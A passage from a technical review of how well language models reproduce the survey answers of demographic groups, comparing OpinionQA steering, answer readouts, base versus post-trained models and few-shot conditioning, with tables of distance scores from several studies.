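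The size of this bonus depends on how much the prompts' relative scores vary from question to question. Suppose three equally good prompts have independent scores on each question, drawn from a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best score on each question will then beat the mean by about 0.04 on average. Real prompts go to the same model, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes the bonus smaller. The bonus is never negative, because the average of the best scores on each question cannot be lower than the average score of the best single prompt.

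The formula can be defended as a deliberately generous measure of what a model could do with ideal prompting, which makes a bad result more convincing. But the score doesn't show what a user would get. Estimating that would require reporting each prompt's score separately, or choosing a prompt using some of the questions and scoring it on the rest.

### Modest gains, spread evenly

Even with this advantage, the gains were modest. Most models moved closer to a group when the prompt named it. The exception was ada, the smallest of OpenAI's text predictors. Santurkar and colleagues found that steering fixed none of the problems they had seen in the unsteered models. Differences between groups remained after steering in all nine models and were smallest in text-davinci-002.

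The differences remained because each model usually improved by about the same amount for every group. If a model starts at 0.78 for Democrats and 0.70 for Republicans, and steering adds 0.04 to each, both scores improve but the gap is still 0.08. A researcher comparing the two parties would still have a much less accurate picture of Republicans, and that error would affect the comparison.

Similar gains across groups are also a reason to doubt that naming the group caused the improvement. If the prompt led a model to reproduce what sets Republicans apart from everyone else, we would expect it to help most where the unsteered model had been furthest off. The gains would be similar everywhere if any extra text before the question made the model better at answering surveys. Santurkar and colleagues report some evidence of this in their appendix. When they added neutral instructions that named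 no group, the text predictors' alignment with the public as a whole rose by about as much as the steering gains.

The measured gain probably mixes at least three effects: picking the best prompt, having more text before the question, and using information the model has learned about the group. Only the last is useful for simulating Democrats and Republicans separately, and the published scores do not isolate it. A placebo test could isolate it by asking the model to answer as a Republican and scoring the result against Democrats. If the wrong label improves the score as much as the right one does, the model is not using the label.

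The team ruled out some simpler explanations by repeating their analysis with other prompt templates and with the answers in a different order. They report that their findings held.

### Near-certain answers

Another difficulty for steering was that text-davinci-003 often put more than 0.99 of its probability on one option, as it did on approval of Joe Biden. On the gun question, though, it split its probability almost evenly between two neighbouring answers.

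How much such certainty lowers the alignment score depends on how divided the group is. For a question with two answers, such as whether respondents approve of the president, the score is 1 minus the difference between the model's share for "approve" and the group's. The shares below are invented.

| Group | Share who approve | Model puts 0.99 on "approve" | Model puts 0.99 on "disapprove" | Even split |
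|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 90% | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Whole public | 55% | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Republicans | 10% | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

A model that puts almost all its probability on approval scores well for Democrats, even though it misses the tenth of them who do not approve. For the public, which is closely divided, it also matches the majority view, but it scores far below a model that splits its probability evenly.

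The table also shows how a steering gain can mislead. Suppose the unsteered model puts nearly all its probability on approval, and puts just as much on disapproval when the prompt names Republicans. Its score for Republicans rises from 0.11 to 0.91, entirely because it has switched to the other party's majority answer. The simulated Republicans are as unanimous as the simulated Democrats were. If independents divide about evenly, neither version of the model represents them well, and switching from one answer to the other does not help.

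A model's near-certain answer can reflect a bias towards an answer letter rather than an opinion. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-2-7B-chat, a post-trained open model from Meta, tended to give a high probability to one token, such as "A", where the human answers were spread out. With the QA prompt on the 500 contentious questions, its average Wasserstein distance from the 22 groups was 0.308, much worse than the 0.178 of a uniform guess. The version without post-training scored 0.173, about the same as the guess.

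### The same prompts on later open models

Suh and colleagues ran the three prompts on four open text predictors, with the same questions and groups. They scored each prompt separately, which removes the best-of-three bonus. These are average distances, so lower is better, and the last two columns use the QA prompt:

| Model | QA | BIO | PORTRAY | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
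| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.172 | 0.196 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.158 | 0.235 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.161 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.143 | 0.209 | 0.118 | 0.174 |

Five of the twelve results for single prompts are worse than a uniform guess, which scores 0.178. No model can be expected to reach 0, because the survey has sampling error. Suh and colleagues estimated that error at 0.031 by repeatedly redrawing the respondents, which leaves a gap of 0.147 between it and the uniform guess. The best result in the table, Llama-3-70B with the QA prompt, closes 0.040 of that gap, or a little over a quarter. Llama-2-7B closes about 3 percent.

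The sizes of these distances suggest that the team divided them by the length of the answer scale, as in the alignment score. If so, the uniform guess has an alignment of about 0.82, and the best model about 0.86.

PORTRAY did worst on three of the four models, which fits the idea that text predictors respond better to a half-filled questionnaire than to an instruction. On Llama-3-70B, PORTRAY and QA differ by 0.071, about twice the 0.035 difference between Llama-3-70B and Llama-2-7B with the QA prompt. A user who had tried only PORTRAY would have concluded that the largest model was worse than guessing.

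Every model reproduced Republicans' opinions less accurately than Democrats'. Sampling error cannot account for the difference, since it is below 0.02 for both parties. It is much larger for the smallest groups. Muslims were 0.7 percent of the respondents in one of the polls, which would be about 35 people in a sample of 5,000, and their sampling error is 0.089. Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.171 from Muslims' opinions is about the same as its distance from Republicans', but much more of it may be sampling error.

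The paper does not report these models' distances without a group in the prompt, so readers cannot calculate how much steering helped. It does include a test close to the placebo test, using groups defined by education. Suh and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B to answer as one educational group, then measured how far its answers were from those of each of the others. Among real people, the further apart two groups are in schooling, the more their answers differ. A model that used the label would show the same pattern, with its answers closest to those of the group named in the prompt. Llama-2-7B showed no such pattern, and the team concluded that the labels could not steer it. This is strong evidence about one small model from 2023 that hardly beat a uniform guess, but it would be rash to extend the conclusion to larger models.

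The groups' answers were predictable enough that a good part of the error left after prompting could have been avoided. Suh and colleagues trained the same four models on thousands of questions from other Pew polls. The distances fell to between 0.094 and 0.106, and the educational pattern appeared in Llama-2-7B's answers, even though the training data left out these polls and several of the groups. Such training requires access to a model's weights or a provider that offers it as a service.

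None of this shows how a closed model from 2026 would do on the original test. Meister and colleagues tested newer closed models on OpinionQA questions, but they also changed how they extracted the answers. Other teams have used the dataset for a different task, predicting individual respondents' answers. Repeating the original test exactly would require log-probabilities, which several leading closed models no longer return.

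### A probe, and old polls

Santurkar and colleagues ask readers to treat OpinionQA as a way to find failures, not as a benchmark to maximize. A model that matched a group perfectly would also reproduce any racist views the group holds. Matching every group at once is impossible, because no single distribution of answers can agree with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Steering avoids that conflict by giving each group its own answers, but in their policy brief, Santurkar and colleagues warn that models can worsen polarization and create echo chambers by answering as a user's own group would. That concern applies more to assistants in everyday use than to a pollster's simulation.

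Santurkar is less cautious in *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, an article from Stanford's institute for AI (HAI). She says there that models that voice some groups' dominant views and underrepresent others "should be more closely aligned". The two statements are compatible, since one can want a model to neglect fewer people without wanting it to copy everyone. But the second is easier to turn into a score to maximize, and researchers have largely done that. Suh and colleagues describe OpinionQA as widely used both to evaluate and to train models. A developer who trains on its questions can raise the score without making the model any better on a new poll. Suh and colleagues guarded against this by leaving OpinionQA's polls out of their training data and checking for questions that appeared in both.

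The dataset is in English and covers only the United States, so it cannot be used to test whether a model could answer as Indian or Brazilian voters would. It also consists entirely of multiple-choice questions, and the probability a model assigns to an answer letter may be a poor predictor of what it would write if asked for a paragraph giving a Republican's view of gun laws.

The age of the polls can make scores either too high or too low. Pew publishes both its findings and the answers of individual respondents, and OpinionQA itself has been public since 2023, so any recent model may have been trained on the questions and results. A model that had memorized how Republicans answered in 2018 would score well even if it couldn't predict their answers to a new question. Opinions have also changed since then, so a model that described the Republicans of 2026 perfectly would lose points wherever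 their views differ from those of Republicans in 2018. Nobody can tell from the score alone which effect is present, and the two may partly cancel. Using a poll that Pew had finished but not yet published would avoid both problems.

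## Asking for percentages or simulating individuals

Santurkar and colleagues measured each model's opinions from its log-probabilities. Meister and colleagues tested whether this method made the models look worse than they were. They found that a single model, steered toward the same groups on the same questions, can do much better or much worse than a uniform guess depending on how the researcher extracts its answers.

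### A biased coin

Meister and colleagues began with a task that requires no knowledge of public opinion. They told GPT-4 how often a biased coin lands heads and had it simulate a flip. If the prompt says 70 percent, the log-probabilities for "H" and "T" should convert to probabilities of about 0.70 and 0.30. GPT-4 instead put far too much probability on one side. It came much closer to the stated figures when they had it write a string of 30 flips or state the probability of each side.

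The prompt gave GPT-4 the right distribution, so the model did not have to learn or recall it. GPT-4 could repeat the number, but its next-token probabilities did not match it. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes the same pattern for both coins and dice.

Counting answers over many separate runs has this problem too, because each run draws from the same next-token probabilities. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.99 for a coin that should land heads 70 percent of the time, a hundred runs will produce about 99 heads, and more runs will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution. When the model writes a string of 30 flips in one run, each flip can depend on the earlier ones. Meister and colleagues found that GPT-4's probability of heads changed from one position in the string to the next, so it was not producing independent flips.

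### The same models under three readouts

After the coin experiments, Meister and colleagues tested models on opinions, using three datasets. From OpinionQA they drew 100 of the 500 contentious questions and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and white Americans. From GlobalOpinionQA, which combines the World Values Survey with Pew's international polls, they took the 100 questions on which countries disagreed most. They built the third dataset, NYT Book Opinions, by having 346 people read summaries of books selected by the *New York Times* and rate, on a four-point scale, how likely they were to read each book. It covers 235 books and compares Democrats with Republicans and men with women, to test whether a model can predict tastes that are not openly political.

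They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Opus and Haiku, and Meta's open Llama 3 70B Instruct, all post-trained. They tried to get three readouts from each model: log-probabilities, a sequence of 30 answers such as "ABBBAAB...", and a verbalized distribution. Anthropic's interface did not return log-probabilities, so Opus and Haiku have only the other two. Every prompt named the group, and half also included some of the group's earlier answers. The distances given here are total variation distances, averaged over all three datasets.

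| Model | Verbalized | Sequence of 30 | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Every verbalized distribution and every sequence scores better than a uniform guess (0.363), and every set of log-probabilities scores worse. Which model looks best also depends on the readout. Of the three models with log-probabilities, GPT-4 is the worst when judged by them and the best by the other two readouts.

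GPT-4's log-probabilities had some value but were far too concentrated. Raising the temperature flattens a distribution without changing the ranking of the answers. When Meister and colleagues did this, GPT-4's distance from the real answers fell from 0.550 to 0.273, while Llama's fell only from 0.495 to 0.469. For each dataset and type of prompt, they picked the temperature that brought the model closest to the real answers, so a pollster would need some questions with known answers to do the same.

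The readout affects the steering gain too. These are GPT-4's distances on the OpinionQA questions, first with no group in the prompt and then with a prompt that only named the group:

| Readout | No group named | Group named | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.400 | 0.181 | 0.219 |
| Sequence of 30 | 0.389 | 0.238 | 0.151 |
| Log-probabilities | 0.714 | 0.507 | 0.207 |

On these questions, a uniform guess has an error of 0.381. Naming the group reduced the error by about the same amount whether Meister and colleagues read GPT-4's log-probabilities or its written percentages. But with the group named, the percentages had less than half the error of a uniform guess, while the log-probabilities still had a much larger error than the guess. A researcher who reported only the gain would miss this difference, and one who reported only the final log-probability score would conclude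 that GPT-4 was useless for this task.

For the book ratings, naming the group made all five models' verbalized distributions less accurate. Opus's error rose from 0.210 to 0.285 and GPT-4's from 0.230 to 0.248. Given only the group's name, no model beat the uniform guess's error of 0.223 with any readout. But the book data are noisy. Only about 18 people from each group rated each book, so even a model that gave the wider group's exact split would miss the recorded one by roughly 0.15, which leaves little room to beat a uniform guess. Noise is a weaker explanation for the harm from naming the group, since it was the same with and without the name.

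### The knowledge-to-simulation gap

Meister and colleagues call the difference between describing a distribution and producing answers that follow it the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They calculate it as

gap = (distance of the sequences / distance of the verbalized distributions) − 1

For GPT-4 this gap is 0.278/0.229 − 1 = 0.21, so its sequences were 21 percent further from the groups than its percentages were. The gap was 44 percent for Opus and 9 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because the gap is a ratio, a model can have a small gap and still simulate poorly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's sequences were worse than GPT-4's, and its gap was small mainly because its percentages were worse too.

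Some of the gap may come from sampling noise, which averages 0.115 in sequences of only 30 answers. If this noise combines with a model's other errors as independent errors usually do, it would raise GPT-4's 0.229 to about 0.26, an increase of around half the measured gap. For Opus, it would explain little more than a quarter of the gap. These shares are upper limits, because a model that chose its 30 answers to fit the percentages would avoid most of the noise.

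For models with a large gap, Meister and colleagues recommend asking for the percentages and then drawing simulated answers from them with an ordinary random number generator.

### People guessing other people's answers

For comparison, Meister and colleagues paid crowd workers to do the same task, estimating what percentage of a group would choose each answer. They collected four estimates for each OpinionQA question and each book. The workers' average distance across these two datasets was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's verbalized distributions, 0.219 for Opus's and 0.259 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's. A uniform guess would score about 0.30.

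Meister and colleagues conclude that the models offer little improvement over a weak baseline, people's guesses about what others think. People are known to misjudge the opinions of the other party, and nobody would accept a survey based on such guesses. In the study's own data, workers were also not significantly better at estimating the opinions of a group they belonged to than those of a group they did not.

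The conclusion is fair if the model is meant to replace a survey. But a model that does somewhat better than a panel of paid guessers, for much less money, could still be useful for a rough first estimate. Professional pollsters, whom the benchmark did not include, would be a harder and more informative comparison.

### Twenty simulated answers or one estimate

Rather than use the sequence readout, most researchers simulate people by running the model once per respondent. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared this with asking for the percentages. The paper used 84 questions on political issues from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. It divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology (five levels), gender and race (white or non-white), which gave 1,680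 combinations of question and group.

For each combination, GPT-4o mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, answered 20 times as a member of the group, giving a justification before each answer. It also estimated the percentages for the whole group in a single request. These percentages were closer to the survey than the simulated individuals in 1,299 of the 1,680 cases, or 77 percent. Their Wasserstein distance from the survey, normalized for the length of the scale, was lower by 0.107 on average, a large difference given that it averaged only 0.09.

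The individual answers varied far too little, and often all 20 runs gave the same one. Their standard deviation was 0.42 too low on average, while that of the written percentages was 0.04 too high. Simulating individuals worked better than asking for percentages mainly where the real group was almost unanimous, because there the model's tendency to repeat an answer happened to be right.

Gong and colleagues also used the group and the wording of the question to predict how far off the written percentages would be. Their best model explained about half of the variation in error on questions it had not been fitted to. The same approach failed completely for simulated individuals. A pollster could use such predictions to decide which questions still need human respondents, but fitting the model requires survey results.

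Two features of the design favour asking for percentages. First, the survey data came out in March 2023 and GPT-4o mini's training text runs to October 2023, so the model may have repeated published results, which is easier when it is asked for percentages. Second, all 20 runs for a group used the same short description, so any variety had to come from the model's random sampling. In silicon sampling, each simulated respondent has a different profile.

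Different profiles do not seem to be enough, however. On 100 OpinionQA questions, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared asking 100 varied personas each question with asking once for the distribution of answers, and asking once did better. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), the simulated respondents were based on the records of 2,414 World Values Survey participants, and their answers were still concentrated on one option.

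### With and without post-training

All of these models had been post-trained, and GPT-3's earlier success on votes raised the suspicion that post-training makes models worse at simulating individuals. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three pairs of open models, each made up of a base model, which has had only pre-training, and its post-trained version. The paper calls simulating individuals and adding them up *emulation*, and asking for the percentages *estimation*.

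They used 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew poll, for the general public and six groups, including Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes. For emulation, the models answered in their own words, as in an interview, and another language model sorted the replies into Pew's four answer categories. These are the average total variation distances:

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
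|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made emulation much worse in every pair and improved estimation in the two larger pairs. The base models emulated about as well by this measure as a uniform guess, which scores 0.271. They did clearly better than a uniform guess by Wasserstein distance, which means their errors tended to fall on neighbouring answers.

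Base models also reproduced the differences between groups more accurately, shrinking them to about 70 percent of their true size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. If Democrats and Republicans really differ by 0.30 on a question, the base models would show a difference of about 0.21 and the post-trained models about 0.60. Raising the temperature did not restore the variety of the post-trained models' replies.

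Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model answers as an assistant playing a Democrat, and that this narrows what it produces. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes outputs less random, and their experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Part of the emulation error may also come from the sorting step, since the sorting model agreed only moderately with a human expert. But the first-token probabilities, which need no sorting, gave the same overall result.

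Users of closed models have a simpler choice than the table suggests, because base models are the better emulators and companies do not offer base versions of their leading models. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, produced the best result in the experiment when asked for estimates. Its error was 0.142, about half that of a uniform guess. It is not known whether a base version of it would emulate people well.

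### Percentages for each respondent

A user can also combine the two approaches by describing one person and asking how likely that person is to give each answer. A model that must pick a single answer tends to pick the most likely one for everyone with the same profile, whereas percentages can preserve the share of people who would answer differently.

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tried eight ways of getting an answer from ten open post-trained models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Three methods used token probabilities. The other five had the model choose from a fixed list, give reasons before choosing, write percentages, or reply freely and then classify its reply, either as a single answer or as percentages. The human data were votes in the 2016 American election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, and answers to seven Pew questions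 on social change. In all, they generated 32 million model answers.

The F1 score measures how well a model predicts individual answers, and is 1 when the model assigns every answer to exactly the right people. Choosing from a list predicted individual votes best. In the 2017 German data, it raised F1 by 0.242 over the log-probabilities of the first token, while writing percentages raised it by 0.233. Percentages did better for subgroups such as women or the residents of one state, lowering the total variation distance in the same data by 0.219, against 0.165 for choosing from a list. In 2025 the two reductions were nearly equal, at 0.296 and 0.287, and in the American data neither method differed significantly from log-probabilities.

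So asking for each person's percentages reduced accuracy about individuals only slightly and usually improved the totals. Having the model reason first did not reliably improve either. The experiment included no closed models, but asking for percentages requires only text, so it works through any interface. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) also asks for percentages and averages them over many personas.

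### What the model would answer itself

Written percentages may also fail to match the answer a model gives when it has to answer, according to Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) in *Speak vs. Know*. They steered three open models toward countries on the World Values Survey and compared each model's most likely answer according to its log-probabilities with the most likely answer according to its written percentages. The two differed on 37 percent of the questions. They regard the log-probabilities as the model's behaviour and the percentages as its knowledge, and argue that a good simulator should reflect both.

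Their solution is a weighted average of the two:

D = w × D_log + (1 − w) × D_verb

They train the weight w to keep D close to the verbalized distribution, with a penalty whenever D's top answer differs from the top answer under the log-probabilities. For GPT-4.1 on OpinionQA, w was 0.24. If GPT-4.1 writes 40/35/15/10 for a question, but its log-probabilities put 10% on the first answer and 90% on the second, the weighted average is about 33/48/11/8, making the second answer the top one.

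Liu and colleagues tested this on the three datasets from the earlier benchmark, with the three open models and with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The top answer matched that of the log-probabilities on 71.6 percent of questions for the verbalized distributions and 95.6 percent for the averaged ones. The averaged distributions were farther from those of the human groups, with a total variation distance of 0.338, compared with 0.288 for the verbalized ones.

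Averaging doesn't help a pollster who wants to know what the group thinks, because it gains agreement with the model's own top answer by moving the estimate away from the group. If the real split in the example is 40/30/20/10, averaging raises the error from 0.05 to 0.18. Liu and colleagues prefer the average because they chose to subtract the distance from the rate of agreement and weight the two equally. Averaging makes more sense for someone who wants to know how a chatbot will behave when it plays a member of the group. Either way, it requires log-probabilities, so it doesn't work on closed models that don't provide them.

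The paper is more useful to pollsters for its comparison of the two readouts. On a scale where 0 means all answers are the same and 1 means an even split, the human groups averaged 0.75, the log-probabilities 0.32 and the verbalized distributions 0.85. The verbalized distributions are therefore somewhat too even, which raises their alignment scores wherever the real answers are also even. When the prompt named no country, the verbalized distributions from one open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, matched Mongolia's answers more closely than those of all but one of the other 65 countries and regions. The model's alignment score for Mongolia was 0.888, but a uniform guess would have scored 0.863.

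Log-probabilities from newer closed models still match group opinions poorly. The scores that Liu and colleagues report imply a total variation distance of 0.55 between GPT-4.1's log-probabilities and the OpinionQA groups' answers, no better than the distance for GPT-4 with a similar prompt.

### What percentages leave out

The evidence favours asking a post-trained model for percentages when the goal is to estimate how one group would answer one question. But percentages obtained separately for each question don't show how the same person's answers to different questions are related, and randomly generating respondents from those percentages cannot recover that information.

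More accurate percentages would not fix this. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) includes a baseline that draws every answer independently from the true human distribution for that question. This baseline is the strongest of those compared on distributions and the weakest on correlations. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) recommends detecting the problem by calculating the correlation between every pair of questions in both the human and the simulated data, then comparing the two sets.

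A user could ask directly how answers to different questions are related, but separate estimates may contradict each other. Suppose a model estimates that half of a group wants stricter gun laws and half wants higher taxes on the rich. It then estimates that 80 percent of those who want stricter gun laws also want higher taxes, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. This would mean that 60 percent of the whole group wants higher taxes, not half, so no real group could fit all the estimates. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) raises this concern about models' answer probabilities, and notes that the order in which a researcher fills in the answers can change the result. Asking for the percentages of every combination of answers at once avoids the contradiction, but is practical only for short questionnaires, since ten questions with four answers each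 have more than a million combinations.

New cross-tabulations are a similar problem. A pollster with individual records can decide after the survey to look at older women in the South. With percentages, she has to make a new request for each such group and question. The 20 groups that Gong and colleagues used required 1,680 estimates, and splitting them by four regions would require 6,720. The estimates for the smaller groups may not match the estimate for the larger one, unless she calculates the larger group's figure from the smaller groups' estimates and population shares. The small-group estimates may also be less reliable. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* found that the percentages a model wrote were reliable for whole populations, but that the model's recall of its training text contaminated claims about subgroups and individuals.

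Simulating individuals produces a record for each one. Simulated individuals can also answer follow-up questions, or respond to a campaign message and then answer again, which Gong and colleagues consider an advantage. Pew Research Center simulated individual panelists in its 2026 test. But the records are useful only if the relationships in them are right, and often they are not. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), Jia and Sharma built personas from the past answers of members of a Dutch survey panel. The personas came closer to the panel's answer distributions but did not reproduce how people's answers fit together. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the best simulated respondents only matched a Gaussian copula. This standard statistical method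 combines each question's answer shares with the correlations between questions, without using a language model.

*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) uses one model to estimate how often each answer occurs and a second to generate whole respondents, then adjusts the respondents so that their totals match the first model's estimates. This reproduced the relationships between answers more accurately without making the results for single questions less accurate, though it still fell short of a fresh sample of real people. Both models require extra training, which many closed models do not allow. With prompts alone, a user could try simulating respondents and weighting them to match the percentages a model writes when asked for them, much as pollsters weight a survey. But weighting cannot add an answer that no simulated respondent gave, and post-trained models often leave out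 minority answers.

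## Showing the model a group's earlier survey answers

When a prompt only names a group, the model has to rely on what it learned about that group in training. A pollster who has surveyed the group before can add its real answers to other questions to the prompt. This is group-level few-shot conditioning, where the examples show what share of the group, such as Republicans or people in Japan, chose each answer.

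### From an old survey to a prompt

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the new question and the group.
2. Among the questions that the group has already answered, find the ones most like the new one.
3. Put those questions in the prompt, each with the group's real answer shares.
4. Ask the model for the group's shares on the new question.

Researchers automate the search with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two questions, their similarity is

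sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suh and colleagues rank a group's old questions by their similarity to the new question and put the most similar one last, directly before the new question. They measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between the lists of numbers that represent two questions. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

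Meister and colleagues print a worked example in the instructions for the people who did the same task as the models. The group is Americans aged 18 to 29. The new question asks whether deaths and injuries in traffic accidents will decrease, increase or stay about the same if driverless vehicles become widespread. The instructions show how the group answered related questions:

| Earlier question about driverless vehicles | The group's answers |
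|---|---|
| How much have you seen or heard about them? | A lot 69%, a little 17%, nothing 13% |
| Would there be much less traffic in major cities? | Likely 65%, not likely 35% |
| Would many people who drive for a living lose their jobs? | Likely 78%, not likely 22% |

The instructions include a sample reply of 60 percent for "decrease", 30 percent for "increase" and 10 percent for "stay about the same". If the real split were 50/20/30 (invented figures), the total variation distance between the reply and the real split would be ½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.20.

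These examples describe young people who have heard a lot about driverless vehicles and expect them to change a good deal, but they don't contain the answer, so the person or model still has to work out what such people would say about accidents. Often the most similar question is much closer than this, because pollsters tend to ask one question several times with a word or two changed. Meister and colleagues noticed such near-duplicates in OpinionQA. To discourage models from copying them, they took the ten most similar questions and kept the five "most distinct in output distribution", which they call the hardest of the similar examples.

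That description does not make clear whether the five examples had to differ from one another or from the answer to the new question. If they had to differ from the answer, the selection used the figures the model was supposed to predict, so a pollster could not repeat it. A pollster would also have no reason to repeat it, because it makes the examples less helpful.

### Five examples added to the group's name

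The benchmark compared prompts that only named the group with prompts that also gave five examples. These are the distances for the percentages the models wrote out, where lower is better.

| Model | OpinionQA, name only | With examples | Books, name only | With examples | Countries, name only | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.248 | 0.208 | 0.319 | 0.237 |
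| Opus | 0.238 | 0.146 | 0.285 | 0.207 | 0.275 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.226 | 0.211 | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.327 | 0.234 |
| Haiku | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.297 | 0.221 | 0.333 | 0.252 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.292 | 0.280 | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.397 | 0.314 |
| Uniform guess | 0.381 | | 0.223 | | 0.486 | |

All fifteen distances fell, though GPT-4's change on OpinionQA is much too small to be meaningful. On average across the five models, the examples reduced the error by 12 percent on OpinionQA, 19 percent on the book ratings and 25 percent on the questions from other countries. This order makes sense if the examples supply information the models lack, since the training text probably contains more about Democrats and Republicans than about public opinion in most other countries.

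For American groups, most of the reduction in error came from naming the group. On OpinionQA, the name cut GPT-4's error by more than half, and adding five examples cut it by only another 0.002. Opus's error fell from 0.452 to 0.238 with the name, then to 0.146 with the examples. Opus ranked fourth of the five models with only the name but was clearly the best with examples, so a pollster who tests models with only group names may pick the wrong one.

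The gain also depends on how the researcher reads the answer. These are the results on OpinionQA for the other two readouts:

| Model | Sequence of 30, name only | With examples | Log-probabilities, name only | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.238 | 0.204 | 0.507 | 0.491 |
| Opus | 0.282 | 0.248 | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.316 | 0.300 | 0.460 | 0.444 |
| Haiku | 0.284 | 0.262 | – | – |
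| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.317 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.519 |

Meister and colleagues report that the examples improved sequences by a statistically significant amount for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. On OpinionQA, which covers American groups, the examples made that model's sequences worse, and its log-probabilities went from somewhat better than a uniform guess to much worse than one. Its sequences stayed about the same on books (0.226 and 0.228) and improved only on countries (0.432 to 0.366).

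Log-probabilities from the stronger models barely benefited either, and those from Llama got worse on books, from 0.525 to 0.629. Newer closed models look similar, since Liu and colleagues' scores imply that five examples raised GPT-4.1's log-probability distance on OpinionQA from 0.55 to 0.57. So most of the evidence that few-shot conditioning helps comes from asking models for percentages.

Examples also help people estimate a group's answers. With five examples, crowd workers' average error on OpinionQA fell from 0.297 to 0.283 for groups they belonged to and from 0.322 to 0.278 for other groups. On the books, it fell from about 0.28 to about 0.24 for both. These gains are about as large as the models' average gains on the same data, so a model does not need any special ability to benefit from the examples.

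### Democrats who read too much

The book ratings show one kind of error that examples correct. Averaged over the 235 books and the five models, prompts that only named Democrats produced a group much keener on reading than the real one:

| Answer | Real Democrats | Simulated, name only |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely to read it | 33% | 13% |
| Very likely to read it | 12% | 25% |

Meister and colleagues found that the examples reduced this gap considerably. Crowd workers who had only the group's name held a milder form of the same stereotype.

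Naming the group had made the models' predictions worse on these questions, and adding examples mostly reversed this. Opus scored 0.207 with the group and examples, about the same as its 0.210 with no group in the prompt. GPT-4 did slightly better than it had with no group, at 0.208 against 0.230. Four of the five models given examples beat the uniform guess, which scored 0.223, but none by more than 0.016, though noise in the book data left little room to do better.

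A model can correct the stereotype without learning what Democrats like to read. All the book questions have the same wording and the same four answers, and only the book changes. Any five earlier books will show that roughly a third of Democrats reply "very unlikely", whatever the books are about, so the model can move all its estimates toward that level.

A group's taste is its preference for some books over others. Real Democrats rated Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* higher than Republicans did, and Republicans gave higher ratings to *Redeployment*, Phil Klay's stories about the Iraq war. A model could match each group's average rating and still miss all such differences. To test for taste, one would subtract the group's average rating from its rating of each book, in both the real and the simulated data, and compare the results.

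### The same method on open text predictors

Suh and colleagues got a much less encouraging result. They tested few-shot prompts on the same four open text predictors and 500 questions they had used with the three OpinionQA prompts. They added 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), run by NORC at the University of Chicago, to see whether the results held for another pollster's questions.

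The results are easiest to compare as shares of the gap between the distance U of a uniform guess and the distance L that sampling error alone would produce. For a method with distance d:

share of the gap closed = (U − d) / (U − L)

The gap is 0.147 on OpinionQA and 0.175 on the GSS, where U is 0.208 and L is 0.033. With examples in the prompt, Llama-3-70B had a distance of 0.166 on OpinionQA, against 0.178 for a uniform guess, so it closed 0.012 of the gap, or 8 percent. Here are the shares for all four models, calculated from the published distances. "Name only" is the QA prompt, which was the best of the three on average.

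| Model | OpinionQA, name only | With examples | Fine-tuned | GSS, name only | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3% | −5% | 49% | 1% | −5% | 50% |
| Llama-2-13B | 5% | 2% | 52% | 7% | 8% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 17% | 3% | 56% | 12% | 19% | 53% |
| Llama-3-70B | 27% | 8% | 57% | 27% | 15% | 64% |

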